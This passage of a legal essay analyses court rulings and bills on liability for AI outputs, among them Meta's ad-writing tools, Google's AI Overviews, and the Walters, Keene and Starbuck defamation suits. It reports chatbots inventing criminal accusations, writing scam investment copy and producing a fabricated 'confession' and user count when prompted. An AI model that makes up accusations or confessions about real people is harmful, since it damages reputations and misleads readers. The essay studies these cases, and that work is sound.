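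*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes three Meta tools that the scammers had allegedly used. One chose an advertisement's format and layout, another mixed and matched images and text that the advertiser had supplied, and the third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write new text and make new images. A Reuters journalist had tried Advantage+ Creative by asking for an advertisement about making "10% weekly returns". It produced several, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised steady weekly income from a "proven system", none of which the journalist had written.

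On 24 March 2026 Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. Meta had argued that its tools were neutral and that only the scammers provided the offending content. Seeborg accepted that the software would not have produced such language without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta", as quoted in Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. This directly answers the argument that a prompt makes the output the user's.

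He also relied on *Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 ruling in the same district on scam advertisements, where Judge Casey Pitts had accepted that improving an advertisement's appearance to attract attention could be enough of a contribution. That ground is weaker because a better layout helps a false claim spread without making it more false, whereas a sentence promising a "proven system" is itself a false statement.

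The same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, a companion case about similar schemes. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms had amplified the scammers' advertisements, not that its software had helped to write them. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* quotes him as calling the amplification allegation "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". The law firm Finnegan notes that he allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, with *Bouck* as a possible guide.

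The *Bouck* plaintiffs' success lasted less than three months. A 1998 federal statute bars many state-law class actions alleging false statements connected with the purchase of securities. Meta argued that if it had helped write the advertisements, the suit was about its own false statements and was therefore barred. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case on 11 June, and another judge in the district followed him in two similar cases in July.

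An accountant suing for libel would not face that obstacle, because her claim does not involve buying shares. But *Bouck* gives her only limited support. Seeborg assumed the allegations were true, as a judge must at that stage, and no one proved which words Meta's software had written. His ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned a company that sold advertising space as well as supplying the text.

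### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has examined a case much closer to Quill's. It concerned Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for the publishing business Verlagshaus24. Those searches produced two overviews that began "Yes" and described the business as using subscription traps, billing for phone calls that never happened and often changing names. The software had confused Verlagshaus24 with unrelated companies, and both overviews cited a law firm's article that did not mention the business.

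Two publishing companies complained to Google on 2 February, by letter and email and then through its online form. Google asked for more information on 24 February. On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I granted most of the injunction they wanted, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I (2026), case 26 O 869/26).

German law distinguishes a direct interferer, who causes the harm itself, from an indirect one, who contributes to someone else's wrong. Search engines have usually been treated as indirect interferers, which have to act only after notice of an obvious violation. The court treated Google as a direct interferer for AI Overviews. It found that the overviews evaluated the results in their own words and structure, even advising customers what to do. "Above all", they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms,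 and it could have compared the text with the sources.

The judges also worried that if Google had to remove only obvious violations, victims of less obvious ones would have "no adequate opportunity to obtain legal protection" (translation from PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*). The publishers could not sue the owners of the source pages, who had never made these accusations. Volokh makes the same argument about another legal system.

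Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that a reader's ability to discover an error does not excuse whoever made it, and that a summary would be of little use if readers had to check it against every link.

The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. It concerns an injunction, which German law allows without fault, and awards no damages. The court also left open whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains, because these publishers had complained. Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the judgment is not final and that Google has said it will appeal.

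German courts have not all taken this approach. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court treated AI Overviews as a "new search result format" and held that Google had no "decisive influence" over their answers, according to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, therefore overstates the agreement in seeing German courts as converging, but also notes that a related case from Hamm may go to the Federal Court of Justice.

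The Berlin case, however, was about trademarks, and the overviews told users where to buy cheaper versions of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) points out that these overviews largely matched the ordinary results, with a link behind each statement, and that the two decisions need not conflict. Together, the decisions fit the approach of Henderson and colleagues quite well, because Google was held responsible for an overview that departed from its sources but not for one that followed them.

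### Claiming free speech while denying authorship

AI companies may also have a defence under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, including some damages awards. In some cases, but not all, a company would contradict itself by arguing both that an output is protected speech and that it is somebody else's information.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned Character.AI, the company's service for conversing with chatbots that play characters. Miers recounts in *Human Problems* (2026) that Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, became romantically attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character and died by suicide after a conversation with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, which asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds and did not rely on Section 230.

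Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. She allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its product to video games and other protected media, but she thought it had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

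A company can rely on its users' right to receive information without claiming to have written that information, just as a bookseller can defend its customers' right to read a novel without having written it. A company that hosts other people's work may also be consistent in asserting its own rights, since it can say that its choice of what to carry is its own expression and that the contents belong to their authors. One federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, rejected a version of this argument in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). It held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them.

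The invented conviction cannot be divided this way. If the developer says the sentence about Quill expresses its own editorial judgment, it identifies itself as the source. If it relies only on readers' rights, it avoids that admission but must still identify the other person who provided the information.

The Munich court's position was even less favorable to developers. It held Google answerable for the overview as its own statement but gave Google's free-speech interest reduced weight, reasoning that an opinion generated by an algorithm did not express anyone's conviction. American law might differ on this point, since the First Amendment also protects an audience's interest in what it hears. But the judgment undermines the idea that responsibility for a statement always comes with a full right to make it.

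## What a plaintiff must still prove, and what legislators propose

A plaintiff who defeats a Section 230 defence must still prove the ordinary elements of defamation, including fault and usually harm. Judges developed these requirements for people who write, edit or sell text. They are awkward to apply to an AI system's output when no employee wrote it or read it before a user did.

Three American cases have tested what a plaintiff must prove since May 2025. OpenAI won one in Georgia without a trial, while Google failed to get the other two, in Delaware and Illinois, fully dismissed.

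### Whether readers take an output as fact

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose board he sat on. The answer stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a syndicated radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters was not a party to the suit, and it contained no such accusation.

Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, OpenAI sought dismissal partly by arguing that ChatGPT's output was not "publication". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reports that Judge Tracie Cason refused without a detailed explanation. The court therefore never gave a reasoned answer to that argument.

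In May 2025, after the parties had exchanged evidence, Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case when the undisputed facts leave nothing for a jury to decide. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* describes the judge's grounds. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have read the answer as stating "actual facts". Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he had seen repeated warnings about errors. He also knew that the data in the version he used ended before the lawsuit began, and within 90 minutes he had concluded that the accusation was false.

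Google later asked a federal court in Illinois to apply the same reasoning to its AI Overviews. The plaintiff, James Keene, had gone to prison on a drug charge and won a pardon by helping the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer. His memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. Volokh's account of the ruling, *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (Reason, 2026), lists four overviews from May and June 2025. Three said that Keene was serving life without parole, and one of those said it was for murdering three women. The fourth said that he had a conviction for drug trafficking. Most allegedly appeared in response to a search for "Jimmy Keene net worth". Each cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements.

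On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let Keene proceed on the three overviews about a life sentence, but not on the one about drug trafficking. Google argued that a standard notice warns users that overviews "may include mistakes". Keene disputed that the notice had appeared, so Durkin could not take it into account at that stage. Google also argued that readers could have checked the linked page. Durkin answered that a citation gives readers less reason to check, because it makes them think the overview is summarising facts they could verify. He distinguished *Walters* because Riehl had deliberately gone to a chatbot and received several signs that its answer was unreliable, whereas someone who types a name into Google is looking for facts.

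The result depends heavily on who asked. If a radio station considering hiring Walters had received the same sentence, Cason's reasoning would have fitted much less well. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes her ruling as narrow and lists cases involving users who do not know that chatbots invent things among the harder ones to come. Goldman notes that if disclaimers alone defeat liability, there is little point in bringing these suits. Disclaimers alone should not be enough, because a warning attached to every answer does not tell the reader which answer to doubt, and few people would use these products if they disbelieved every answer.

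### Publication and harm

Publication requires only one recipient other than the plaintiff, but even one can be hard to find because chatbot conversations are private and people often discover a false output by typing in their own names. Keene could point to relatives, friends and acquaintances who had seen two of the overviews. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, had less evidence of publication.

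Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 outputs from the preceding ten weeks. The outputs included statements that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. He alleges that Google's AI invented all of it, and Google does not contend that any of it is true. Google moved to dismiss, arguing that he had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. Judge Adams denied the motion in full on 24 July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

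Starbuck alleged that two people he did not name had approached him about things Google's AI had told them, and that his children and colleagues had also received false outputs. He also relied on the AI's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not claim the system routinely fabricated information and then ask the court to believe this figure. Adams replied that she had to draw reasonable inferences in Starbuck's favour, and that the figure might be right.

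That has more to do with Delaware procedure than with AI. A Delaware complaint survives if success is reasonably conceivable, a lower standard than the plausibility federal courts require. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) calls the state's pleading rules unusually permissive. A model answering one user ordinarily has no records of other users' conversations, so the figure is probably also made up. Google's own logs would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

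Cason's simplest ground in *Walters* was the lack of harm. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, and he could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. The law sometimes presumes damages without proof of injury, but Walters had admitted there was no injury. Starbuck, by contrast, described his fear that someone would attack him or his family over crimes he had not committed. Adams found this enough even under the law of Tennessee, Starbuck's home state, which does not presume damages.

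Google's three arguments did not include Section 230, and Cason did not rely on it in ruling for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) concentrated on defamatory meaning, fault and damages. The companies may have doubted that the defence would work, but their silence does not settle whether it would. Google also stated in a footnote that it was assuming only for purposes of its motion that an AI output "can be defamatory", so Adams took no position on that either.

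### Whose knowledge counts

Fault is the hardest element to apply to a model. A private person must generally prove at least negligence. A public figure must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with actual malice, meaning that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

A plaintiff can look for actual malice in the choices people make before a model produces a false statement, when they design and release the system, and afterward, when they decide what to do about a complaint. Walters attacked the earlier choices, and Starbuck's best evidence concerns the later ones. *Can AI Defame?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, sets out an argument developers can make that hallucinations (a model's inventions) do not result from human choice and so cannot involve actual malice. This would be right, and no public figure could ever win, if the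 only moment that mattered were when the model produced the sentence.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes make things up. Cason rejected this argument, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that she thought it would impose strict liability, meaning liability however careful the defendant had been. Under that theory, anyone running a language model would have to pay for every mistake it made. Walters had also produced no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

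The think tank AEI welcomes the ruling because it gives other companies a reason to work on reducing errors. Goldman is more doubtful about measuring care by industry practice, since OpenAI largely sets that practice and smaller firms may be unable to match it. Walters lost this point for lack of evidence, but a plaintiff whose expert could identify an inexpensive check that would have caught the error would have a much stronger negligence claim.

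Cason also held that Walters, whose programme reached a large national audience, was a public figure who had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to prevent such errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut him. There was also no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false. Goldman reads the ruling as implying that taking steps against hallucination always rules out actual malice. That rule would be too generous to a company that had already received a complaint about a specific falsehood, because the company could take general care in building a system and still know that the system keeps making one false accusation.

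Adams explained that a plaintiff suing an institution must prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan*. The newspaper's own files contained stories that contradicted an advertisement it had printed, but the Supreme Court held that this did not prove the responsible staff knew of the errors. Under this rule, an AI developer does not "know" the truth about someone merely because it appears somewhere in the training text.

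Responsibility is less clear for an output that nobody chose to publish. Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023 about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, which had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. That month Google merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini. Starbuck wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters.

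Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) suggests that Google could be liable for the Bard statements, but the court treated them only as evidence of what Google knew. The 22 outputs Starbuck is suing over all came after the two letters.

Google argued that Starbuck had not disclosed what the letters contained, and that its lawyers were not the people responsible for its AI. Adams found it possible that the letters had identified the same 22 accusations and reached the staff who could act on them. She was also not convinced that the legal department was not among those responsible, because running such a system "is certainly a team effort". Starbuck's allegation that Google ignored his warnings distinguished his case from *Walters*, which had no comparable evidence.

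This is the most useful part of the opinion, but it leaves Starbuck with a timing problem. The first output in the suit is dated two days after the second letter, so the letters could have identified these accusations only if Google's AI had already made them. If the letters complained about claims involving the Capitol riot and the system then invented a shooting, Google knew the system was unreliable about Starbuck but didn't know about the shooting. A jury might find that reckless after enough episodes, but recklessness would be easier to prove if Google had ignored a complaint about the same claim.

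Adams also declined to disregard the AI's supposed admission that Google had given it a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics the company's executives disliked. She thought the system might be able to examine its own design and report on it accurately. But such an admission is weak evidence of what people at Google knew, which is the relevant question, because a chatbot that fabricates a criminal record can also generate a false confession when a user asks for one.

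### Liability after a complaint

Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* had proposed a rule for this situation. If someone tells a developer that its system is making a specific false accusation, and the developer lets it continue, the developer may be liable for later repetitions. This resembles the distributor standard that protected CompuServe. *Zeran* does not bar liability when the accusation is the developer's own information, because that case concerned posts by someone else.

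In principle, a private plaintiff such as Ada Quill, the accountant, need not have complained first, because she could prove that the developer was negligent from the start. After *Walters*, that looks difficult without expensive expert evidence, so a complaint may matter in practice for her too, and it is close to essential for a public figure.

Keene complained to Google three times in 2025, and he says that it apologised each time and blamed an AI error. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he filed a new complaint on 14 October alleging that an overview in June 2026 again described him as serving a life sentence in a North Carolina prison, and that another in September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". The site reports that he must prove actual malice as a limited public figure. The repeated claim about a life sentence is his stronger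 evidence of malice, because Google had allegedly apologised for the same error a year earlier.

Developers can object that they have no reliable way to delete a single claim from a model. The claim is not stored as a sentence that an engineer can find and remove, and the model may produce it again in different words. A filter that checks each answer before the user sees it is easier to build, but it can be very crude. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. The filter blocked the false claim, but it also blocked true statements about him and about anyone else with the same name.

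A developer that investigates a complaint and applies a reasonable filter has not recklessly disregarded the truth, even if the filter misses a paraphrase, because the law does not require perfect deletion. A developer that does nothing about the complaint has a much weaker defence.

False complaints are the more serious problem. A politician who was convicted of a crime could report a true statement about the conviction as fabricated, and a cautious company might block the statement without checking whether it is true. The concern behind *Zeran* therefore applies to AI outputs. But a complaint alone does not establish actual malice. Courts have long accepted that a newspaper may print a story its subject denies, and a plaintiff must still prove that the statement was false.

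AI errors are also often easier to check than a stranger's post. AOL could not readily tell whether an anonymous user's accusation was true, but anyone at Google could have opened the Wikipedia page about Keene. The rule would work best if it covered only complaints that identify the output and give the developer a verifiable reason to think it is false. Some companies would still block too much, because investigating a complaint costs more than blocking the output.

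### Suing over the design

A plaintiff can also argue that the developer designed the system badly. The plaintiff must then show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, for example by checking that a cited page supports the accusation attributed to it. The plaintiff does not have to show that an employee knew about a particular sentence, and this approach could protect people who have not yet discovered what a chatbot tells others about them. But it requires evidence about how the system works and what the alternative would cost, which Walters lacked.

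Some forms of product liability do not require proof of carelessness. But product liability developed mainly for physical injuries, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas and expression in the book were not a product. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway similarly allowed product claims about defects in the Character.AI app but not about the ideas or expression in it.

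A design claim over a false report of a conviction is difficult because the words themselves do the damage. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court also held that the Constitution bars states from imposing defamation liability without fault, and public figures generally cannot avoid the actual malice rule by relabeling a claim about reputation. Design claims are therefore better suited to a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself than to one that libels someone. In libel cases, they are mainly useful for showing what reasonable care would have involved.

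### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. It would have withdrawn Section 230's protection, apart from the provision on good-faith moderation, from any claim whose underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service. The bill defined generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. It would not have made developers automatically liable, and Walters would still have lost for the same reasons.

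Critics objected to the word "involves" because many ordinary services now contain some generative AI, such as a tool that suggests wording or translates a post. If a user wrote a libel and the website's software only translated it faithfully, the victim could argue that the conduct involved generative AI and that the website had lost its protection. Under the material contribution test, it would matter whether the software had added anything unlawful, but the bill included no such test. Hawley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in December 2023, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

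The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. Plaintiffs would then not have to argue that software is a product. The Act could not remove the constitutional requirement of fault in cases about reputation, so a public figure in Starbuck's position would probably still need to prove actual malice.

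In December 2025, Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham proposed a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law. The better argument is that Section 230 does not cover accusations a chatbot invents, and if so, repeal would make little difference to them. It would matter much more when a chatbot accurately quotes a defamatory web page. The developer would then have to rely on the common-law categories, and a court would have to decide whether it was more like CompuServe or Prodigy. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.
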